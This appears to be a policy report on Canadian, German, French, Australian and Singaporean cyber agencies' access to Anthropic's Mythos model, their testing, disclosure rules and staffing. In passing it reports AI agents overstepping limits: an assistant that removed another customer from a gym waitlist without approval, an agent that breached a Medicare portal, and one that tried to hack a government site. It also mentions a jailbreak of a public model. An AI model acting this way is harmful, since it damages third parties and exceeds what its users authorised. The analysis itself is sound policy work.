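In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that exercise before.

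The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) said on 30 April that dividing a network often stopped Mythos, but the UK institute's post only weakly supports that claim. In Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the office part, so the test could not show how well it would attack the industrial part. Two weeks after ASD's notice, the newer version finished the whole exercise. ASD may have had more information from its British partners, but an agency with its own copy of the model could have checked the claim instead of relying on someone else's test.

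### Scanning software and evaluating a model

Glasswing is mainly a programme for scanning software. A partner runs Mythos on its own code, gets a list of possible flaws and repairs the real ones. The partner learns a lot about its code but only a little about the model. If Mythos finds nothing, the partner can't tell whether the code is clean or the model missed something.

An evaluator needs targets whose flaws it already knows and permission to publish the results, including those the developer dislikes. It is unclear whether Glasswing's terms allow such publication. In June, Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to add in later expansions, which suggests they had not been a priority until then.

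The table shows what is public about each agency's access.

| Agency | April and May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSE (Canada) | No Canadian department had access on 14 April | Access through its Cyber Centre by 2 June |
| BSI (Germany) | Talks with Anthropic, but no test | Germany reportedly included; nothing public about BSI's own access |
| ANSSI (France) | No access on 30 April | France reportedly included; nothing public about ANSSI's own access |
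| ASD (Australia) | Did not say whether it had asked for access | Australian government included; ASD has not said whether it has the model |
| CSA (Singapore) | Government had no access on 5 May | No public sign of access |

### Canada gave the model to its network defenders

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic executives on 14 April but would not tell reporters whether he had asked for Mythos. Osman and Hemmadi (2026) report in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that he left the meeting confident in the government's defences, citing the skills of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CSE's Cyber Centre.

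Seven weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. Solomon confirmed the same day that the Canadian government had joined and had access to Mythos through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He did not say which Canadian companies had access.

Solomon told BetaKit that Mythos would help Canada's defenders understand vulnerabilities, "test systems responsibly" and strengthen protection for government services. He was referring to tests of Canada's own systems and did not mention testing Mythos itself. There is no public sign that the Canadian AI Safety Institute could use the model.

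The Cyber Centre then used Mythos in its pilot with detection rules, but the pilot did not evaluate the model itself. Canada had the model, a lab and skilled staff in one place by the summer, so it was probably better able than the other four countries to publish an evaluation.

### Germany and France had to rely on conversations

Politico asked eight European cyber security agencies about Mythos and found that only BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said in April that her staff had not been able to test Mythos but had learned something about how it worked from talking to its developers. dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) quotes her as expecting "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities".

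Such conversations are useful because a developer can explain how it ran its tests and which kinds of flaws the model finds most easily. But BSI could learn only what Anthropic chose to tell it and could not try the model on German systems.

The *Financial Times* reported that the June expansion covered both Germany and France. Anthropic admits organisations, not countries, so this does not show that BSI or ANSSI got the model. The German partner could be a power company or a software maker. A week after the expansion, Newswav still said only that BSI was in contact with Anthropic. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said at the time that Germany's planned AI institute should quickly test new models such as Mythos, which suggests that no German body was doing so yet. Neither BSI nor the institute, which opened at the end of August, appears to have announced a test since.

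ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 30 April that the agency had no access to Mythos, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). He said ANSSI was analysing the model from indirect accounts, which called for some caution. He saw Mythos as a marked step in a trend already under way in AI, and thought other developers were reaching similar levels.

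Strubel also told the inquiry that a model like Mythos was not necessarily able to carry out a whole attack alone. He said a person still had to understand the network and link the actions together. More than two weeks earlier, the UK institute had reported that Mythos had linked all 32 steps of an attack without such help. Strubel may have been thinking of real, defended networks, which the institute's test did not cover, but he didn't make that distinction.

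In May, France's Campus Cyber (2026) judged that the improvement was probably real, but wanted an independent European check to confirm it. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that neither ANSSI nor ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had published an official position on Mythos by the end of that month. ENISA was reportedly among the organisations that gained access in June.

Some people in France opposed any use of Mythos on government code. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, told parliament that scanning the army's code with Mythos would create a dependence that France could hardly reverse. He also argued that other models, including Mistral's, could find the same flaws, as The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* reports. Mensch sells a competing product, but his concern about dependence is reasonable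 for secret code. It is a much weaker objection to evaluating the model, because evaluators can test it on an invented network that contains nothing secret.

### Australia told agencies they could manage without it

Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms* reports that a journalist asked ASD in April whether it had sought access to Mythos. ASD did not answer the question, but replied that it "works tirelessly to explore technical innovation" and build partnerships with industry. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian government agencies that spring without giving them the model.

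The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* (2026), written by the Department of Home Affairs, says that government agencies can protect themselves without using the most capable frontier models. It warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes known flaws, old systems and careless security more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, agencies have to follow the advisory, but it does not ban them from using advanced AI for defence.

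This is good advice for most departments. A department that runs Microsoft software usually cannot scan Microsoft's code, so it benefits from Mythos only when Microsoft finds a flaw and the department installs the update. National auditors have found that some agencies are slow to install updates. The advice is less convincing for an agency that writes its own software, since nobody else will scan it. It also does not settle whether ASD or the Australian AI institute should have the model, because someone in government needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do.

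On 3 June, Australian time, ASD welcomed the expansion of Glasswing to "the Australian government and other Australian private companies", according to Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*, but it did not say whether it had access itself. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* says the recipients include national security agencies. ASD would be an obvious choice, but its access is unconfirmed. Anthropic would not name any Australian partners. Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos* reports that none of the nearly 40 companies and government agencies the publication asked would confirm having the model, and that the four biggest banks were still waiting for it.

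ASD may have good reasons not to answer, since an answer might show attackers which systems it had checked. But the public can't tell whether ASD's later advice on frontier models drew on any experience with Mythos.

### Singapore said plainly that it had no access

Singapore was more open about its lack of access. In May, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the government did not have access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. The ministry acknowledged that "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves". CSA was leading the government's assessment, using published evaluations, threat intelligence and discussions with AI developers. It was also working with partners who had access.

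On the same day, CSA wrote to the boards of companies that run critical systems, asking them to review their defences. The ministry said the government was also building its own AI tools for finding and repairing flaws, to avoid depending on a single supplier. CSA's annual threat review, which CSA (2026) summarised on 30 June, used Mythos as an example of how AI speeds up the search for flaws but reported no test of the model.

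Singapore was not among the countries that the *Financial Times* named in June. The list may be incomplete, because TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats 14 of those names, while Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries.

Singapore's government has tried to get access to frontier models through other companies. On 12 June the regulator IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of obtaining such models for safety and security tests, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). TechNode Global reports that the two will also work on a policy for "trusted access". CSA renewed its own agreement with Google in October 2025, but *Google & CSA join forces to boost Singapore cyber resilience* (Williams, 2025) describes it as a way to strengthen the country's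 defences. IMDA's agreement is therefore the more promising one for testing models, although IMDA does not specialise in attacks.

### The shutdown in June

In June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. A few days later it withdrew the model on the orders of the US government, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic zieht öffentlicher Mythos-KI den Stecker* (2026). Somebody had apparently found a jailbreak, according to WinFuture's *In nur 24 Stunden* (2026).

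The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a restricted model called Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to SUTD's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* The block lasted until about the end of the month. ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026) reported on 1 July that the US government had dropped it.

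It is unclear whether Glasswing's foreign partners also lost Mythos Preview, the older version. Canada had announced its access ten days before the shutdown. The Cyber Centre's published sample rule is dated 13 July, so the project was evidently under way by then, but the centre has not said whether the order interrupted the work.

Strubel had warned the French inquiry about this danger six weeks earlier. He said a foreign government could use export controls to cut off a digital service, which he called a "kill switch". An agency that builds its testing around one American model could lose access to it halfway through a series of tests, with no legal remedy.

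A member of Singapore's parliament asked how the government would protect its access to frontier models after the American order. In July, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore would work with several providers. It added that most users do not need the very best models, but named cyber security as one of the exceptions.

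### Who decided which countries got Mythos?

An agency's skill at testing models seems to have made little difference to Anthropic's choice of partners. Anthropic mostly chose partners whose software many other organisations depend on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet its security requirements. An agency could satisfy both conditions without knowing how to evaluate a model. The UK institute is probably an exception, since it had been testing models for about three years.

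Intelligence alliances explain somewhat more about who got access. The American and British governments got Mythos first, and of the five governments covered in this report, only Canada's and Australia's are officially confirmed to have been included. All four countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But Canada and Australia waited eight weeks, as long as France and Germany did, and the June group reportedly included India and Switzerland, which are not formal military allies of the United States.

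The US government's consent mattered throughout. Anthropic said in April that it was coordinating with the government on the "timing, scope, and structure" of any access abroad, and it consulted the government again before the June expansion. The shutdown then showed that the government could also withdraw access.

The best explanation is that Anthropic chose the partners and the US government could overrule it. European authorities had no legal way to demand Mythos, because the EU's AI rules apply only to models on the European market and Anthropic had not released it there. President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking American developers to give US agencies their most powerful models for cyber security tests up to 30 days before a wider release. The arrangement is voluntary, and none of the five agencies appears to have announced a similar one.

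Australia's planned AI safety law may change this for its AI institute, but ASD seems to have no public testing agreement with a developer.

### Tests that needed nobody's permission

Lack of access does not fully explain why the five agencies published so little. Singapore's ministry told parliament in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos and was more widely available. ASD had also noted that cheap downloadable models could reproduce many of Mythos's methods. Once the block on Fable 5 ended, an agency could also test a Mythos-class model as an ordinary customer, although the safeguards would probably stop some of the attacks it wanted to measure.

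The computing would not have cost much. At an assumed price of US$5 per million tokens, ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would have cost US$5,000 per model. The main expense is employing people who can build a realistic network, check that the attack is possible, and work out why a model failed.

CSE and ASD probably have staff who can do this testing, and BSI's staff have won contests in attacking cryptographic chips. Any of the three could have tested GPT-5.5 against a network with alarms and human defenders. ANSSI came closest to publishing this kind of work, in its December report with Inria and PEReN, but there seems to be no public evidence connecting that report with Mythos.

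## Which AI risks lay outside the agencies' expertise and powers?

Hacking is the only dangerous skill of frontier models that all five agencies are well placed to judge. AI institutes also study whether models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether they deceive their operators or escape their control, and how they affect the people who use them. None of the five agencies appears to have published its own test on any of these other subjects. The partial exceptions are mostly advice about AI agents that do harm without an attacker.

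| Risk | What an AI institute might do | The agencies' visible work |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Have scientists judge whether a model's answers would help a novice | None of their own, though ANSSI belongs to an institute that studies the subject |
| Deception and loss of control | Give a model chances to cheat or leave its test environment, and count how often it does | Advice from ASD, CSE and CSA on limiting agents |
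| Effects on users | Follow people who rely on a chatbot for advice or company | Consumer protection and warnings about disinformation |

### Weapons, wayward agents and users

A hacking test has a fairly clear result, because the model either takes over the target computer or doesn't. Nobody can safely test a nerve agent recipe by following it, so the testers need chemists who can spot a missing step. They also have to keep the model's answers secure, because some may be correct. Signals intelligence agencies have secure rooms but probably employ few chemists.

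ANSSI does not seem to have described any role of its own in INESIA's work on these weapons. In Germany, Pralle and colleagues describe proposals for the new institute to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as loss of control. The institute would then need experts whom BSI has had little reason to employ. Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) promises in its AI strategy to counter "AI-enabled adversaries". A terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens would fit that description, but CSE's published work is about hackers and foreign states.

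ASD has paid more attention to agents that act in unintended ways. In August 2026 it responded to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not approved either method. ASD treated the case as an example of the "goal misalignment" described in the Five Eyes guide to agents.

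This was a warning, not an experiment. An AI institute could build a copy of the booking site, give several models the same task a few hundred times, and count how often each one removed a stranger from the list. It could then test whether clearer instructions helped.

Limiting what an agent can do, the agencies' usual remedy, is still valuable because it works whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. The gym's server could have blocked one customer from changing another's booking. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that ASD gave developers similar advice, including to authenticate users properly. But nobody can tell from such limits whether the next model will be more likely to look for a way around them.

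The Medicare breach shows that a safety problem can look like an ordinary security problem. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity" (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). But the company told the government about a security flaw, and the report reached ASD's cyber centre on 15 September, about four days before the AI institute heard of it.

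The agencies have done least on how chatbots affect the people who use them. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice can be harmed even if nobody has attacked the system. One of BSI's AI units also deals with consumer protection, but the agency's main AI publications are about attacks and audits. CSE has run a campaign against online disinformation, some of it made with AI, and the campaign's advertisements appeared more than 44 million times. The campaign encourages people to doubt what strangers post, which has little to do with trusting a chatbot too much.

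Australia has looked beyond ASD for expertise on the wider risks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia's representative on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, an independent expert review of the scientific evidence, came from the research agency CSIRO. Before the country had an AI institute, The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* called for one to carry out "sovereign evaluations". The Strategist belongs to a defence think tank, which might have been expected to prefer ASD for the job.

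### Enforcement powers

More experts would not remove every obstacle, because some come from the agencies' other duties. The table shows which agencies each one affects.

| Limit | BSI, ANSSI and CSA | CSE and ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may fear enforcement | Yes | Much less, since both mostly advise |
| The agency may gain from keeping a flaw secret | No, since they run no intelligence or offensive operations | Yes |
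| Outsiders cannot check secret methods | Sometimes | Often |
| Public pay makes hiring harder | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a developer discovers that users can get its new model to plan an attack on a power station, and the developer wants advice before releasing it. BSI has the right experts, but it also enforces German cyber security law. A frank email could become evidence in a later case, so the developer may consult its lawyers first and then tell BSI as little as possible.

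The usual answer is a separate institute that does not regulate. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) argue that such a body could more easily build the trust it needs to work with AI companies on security. Both work at Kira, the centre that lobbied for the German institute. They wanted it kept separate from the Federal Network Agency for the same reason, but the government has since made that agency one of the institute's two parent bodies.

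The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anthropic talked to BSI about Mythos despite the agency's powers, though talking is much easier than handing over a model.

Wählisch points out that the institute, which has no powers, could lose access to a company's next model if it criticizes the company harshly. The company can also mention the government's tests in its own report without disclosing what the testers found.

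Separating the two jobs is still sensible, provided serious findings reach someone who can act on them. As long as BSI's staff do part of the German institute's work, developers will want a written rule on which results may go back to BSI. The rule could, for example, let testers report an immediate danger to the public but not every weakness they find.

### When to reveal a software flaw

CSE and ASD have a different conflict of interest. When they keep a security flaw secret to use it for spying, criminals can also use it to attack systems at home. Both agencies have published rules for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw.

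ASD's *Responsible release principles* make disclosure the default for flaws ASD finds, but it may keep one that offers a new opportunity to collect foreign intelligence. Technical experts consider each flaw first. If they want to keep it, they work out how to protect Australian systems in the meantime, and a board of senior managers then considers the case. ASD reports all these decisions every year to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, and sends the defence minister a copy.

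CSE describes its process, the Equities Management Framework, in more detail:

1. Experts from the Cyber Centre, the intelligence branch and the research branch assess how dangerous the flaw is and what could reduce the danger.
2. A review board tries to reach a consensus. One of its two chairs comes from the Cyber Centre and the other from signals intelligence, and the federal police and the security intelligence service also have members.
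3. If the board can't agree, the decision goes to the head of the Cyber Centre and the deputy chief for signals intelligence.
4. If they can't agree either, it goes to the chief of CSE.
5. If CSE keeps the flaw, it has to review the decision within twelve months, or sooner if it learns something important.

For a flaw in an internet router, CSE would ask whether the government, critical infrastructure or many other Canadians use that router, who could exploit the flaw and how much damage they could do. It would weigh this risk against the flaw's value for intelligence, and consider whether it could get the same result another way. A flaw in equipment that only a foreign army uses is therefore much more likely to stay secret.

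Giving the defenders an equal place on the board is a good safeguard, but everyone who can break a tie works for CSE. The agency is also less clear than ASD about whether it discloses by default. In the *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*, which is older than the agency's current law, CSE favours disclosure unless there is a very good reason against it, but in the framework itself it promises only to choose whatever best protects Canada's security.

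Neither agency seems to publish how many flaws it withholds. In 2025–26, CSE's work with a military college led it to disclose three flaws to companies such as Microsoft and Netgear, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number it withheld.

The Strategist's *Balancing secrecy and openness* praised ASD for publishing its principles at all, while the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, called CSE's practices opaque and argued that they may discourage people from reporting flaws. The Dais also warned that researchers who report a flaw in good faith can face criminal liability in Canada.

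Canada's intelligence watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), told CSE in September 2023 that it would examine the process, as letters in NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025) show. By July 2025, NSIRA had listed the review as submitted, but the findings do not seem to be public.

AI should change how the agencies apply these rules. ASD promises to disclose a flaw if a malicious actor is likely to find and exploit it. Models such as Mythos make that likely for many more flaws, so ASD should now keep fewer of them secret. Twelve months is also a long time between reviews when a new model could find the same flaw next week. CSE can reconsider sooner, and should whenever flaw-finding models improve markedly.

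The Cyber Centre now has such a model. CSE's framework covers flaws that CSE discovers in its own research or obtains in other ways, so it would presumably cover those that Mythos finds. It is unclear whether Anthropic's terms would let CSE keep such a flaw for intelligence work.

The framework fits flaws in AI models less well. CSE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that gives an unauthorised user access to a system. A prompt injection that steals a file probably meets this definition, but a jailbreak may not, because the person using it can be authorised to use the model. If CSE found a jailbreak that made a popular model explain how to grow a pathogen, it is unclear whether the framework would require anyone to consider telling the developer. CSE could settle this by adding a sentence to the definition that says whether jailbreaks count.

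### Secrecy and outside checks

Outside readers often find mistakes that the testers missed. For example, they can question the perfect score of the Cyber Centre's detection rule only because the centre published the attacks it used to test the rule.

Secret intelligence can also make a test better. If CSE learned from intercepted messages how a foreign group breaks into government ministries, it could build a test network with the same weaknesses and see whether a model could break in the same way. An AI institute that relies on public reports may be testing outdated methods. CSE couldn't publish the details, but it could probably publish the number of attempts, the success rate and a comparison with older models.

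The agencies publish some technical work, such as the Tutte Institute's software and BSI's white papers. In 2024 a federal advisory group asked Canada's security agencies for detailed descriptions of the AI they use and plan to use. CSE and the security intelligence service agreed that transparency was important but said their mandates limited what they could disclose, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

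Canada's intelligence watchdog, NSIRA, can partly substitute for public scrutiny because it has a legal right to everything the departments it reviews hold, except cabinet confidences, and may inspect some technical systems itself. On 27 October 2025, it told the Prime Minister and twelve other ministers that it was reviewing how departments define, use and govern AI in national security work. The letter, in NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), also went to the heads of agencies not usually associated with spying, including the food inspection agency. NSIRA wants the review to provide a baseline for later ones and to reveal gaps or risks. It listed the review as in progress in December 2025, and no findings seem to have appeared in the year since.

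NSIRA is also becoming more technical. In 2025–26 it tried out a new kind of short review at CSE. According to NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Communications Security Establishment (CSE) Activity*, its reviewers need direct or guided access to CSE's systems. Such access is a big improvement on reading what CSE has written about itself.

Outside checks are useful because an agency may not give its minister a full picture of its work. An earlier NSIRA review, *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities*, found that CSE's reports to its minister on cyber security lacked clarity and detail. If this happened with ordinary network defence, it could easily happen with secret AI tests.

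Still, NSIRA mainly reviews whether an agency acts lawfully and governs its tools properly. It could confirm that CSE followed its own rules for testing a model without noticing that the test was too easy. To catch such a flaw, CSE would need a few security-cleared AI specialists from outside the agency, perhaps from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, to review its methods in private. ASD could make a similar arrangement with Australia's institute.

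### Pay and hiring

All five agencies are public employers and compete with AI companies that can pay far more. Comparable pay figures for AI specialists are scarce, so staff numbers are a more practical guide. Fox and Leicht put the UK institute's staff at more than 100 in March 2025. By 2026 it had more than 250, compared with about 30 in BSI's Saarbrücken office. The UK institute is also part of a government, so its growth shows that public employers can hire quickly. Fox and Leicht attribute its success partly to sufficient resources.

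By contrast, CSE seems to have little trouble keeping people. Only 2.8 percent of its employees left in 2025–26, not counting retirements and fixed-term jobs. It also hired 91 students into full-time roles that year. The work itself may be part of the attraction, since hardly any other Canadian employer can legally break into a foreign network.

But this figure covers all staff, from linguists to accountants. If CSE had 50 AI specialists and ten of them left for AI companies, its overall rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Security clearance is another obstacle for the signals agencies. The UK institute recruited well-known specialists from abroad, many of whom would have trouble getting a top-secret clearance in a country they had just moved to.

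Civilian institutes can have the pay problem too. Canada's and Australia's are offices inside government departments, so they probably have much the same difficulty as the agencies, with less money and a shorter record to attract applicants.

### What the agencies have that a new institute lacks

CSE planned a budget of C$1,041.7 million for 2024–25, about a hundred times the C$10 million a year that the Canadian AI Safety Institute first received. Most of CSE's money is for work unrelated to AI, but an agency of that size can move ten people to an urgent project without waiting for a new budget. The institute's first funding was for five years, which makes it harder to offer staff long-term careers.

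CSE also runs a top-secret computer network that eight federal organisations use. A closed network could be used to test whether a model can carry out a classified method of attack. This is easiest with a model that anyone can download. The developer of a model like Mythos would have to install a copy inside the secure system, because CSE could hardly send classified material to a company's ordinary servers.

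Years of incident records are even harder for an institute to obtain. The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents in 2025–26. It identified 71 percent of them itself and notified the organisation. It therefore sees many intrusions that nobody has reported, including how the attackers got in and where they got stuck. An institute could use anonymised records to make its test networks more realistic. The records would be less useful for measuring how often attackers use AI, because that use may leave no trace, and they don't cover biological weapons or unhealthy reliance on chatbots.

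The agencies also have a recognised role in protecting government networks, though their powers differ. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) calls itself the government's "technical and operational authority" for cyber security. According to Global News' *An AI agent tried to hack Canadian government website, researchers say* (2026), Transluce reported on 28 September that an AI agent had tried to hack a government website, and the centre issued a statement the next day. An AI institute, by contrast, would normally need a department's permission even to look at that department's server logs.

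In Australia, ASD provides technical advice, but the Department of Home Affairs issues mandatory directions to government bodies, as it did after the Medicare breach. Digital Watch reports that ASD wrote an annex to Home Affairs' advisory on frontier AI.

Authority over a network does not guarantee its security. CSE reports that Canada's Auditor General examined the protection of federal networks in 2025–26 and found the overall plan sound. Within months, intruders had stolen data from those networks. The foreign minister said the breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).
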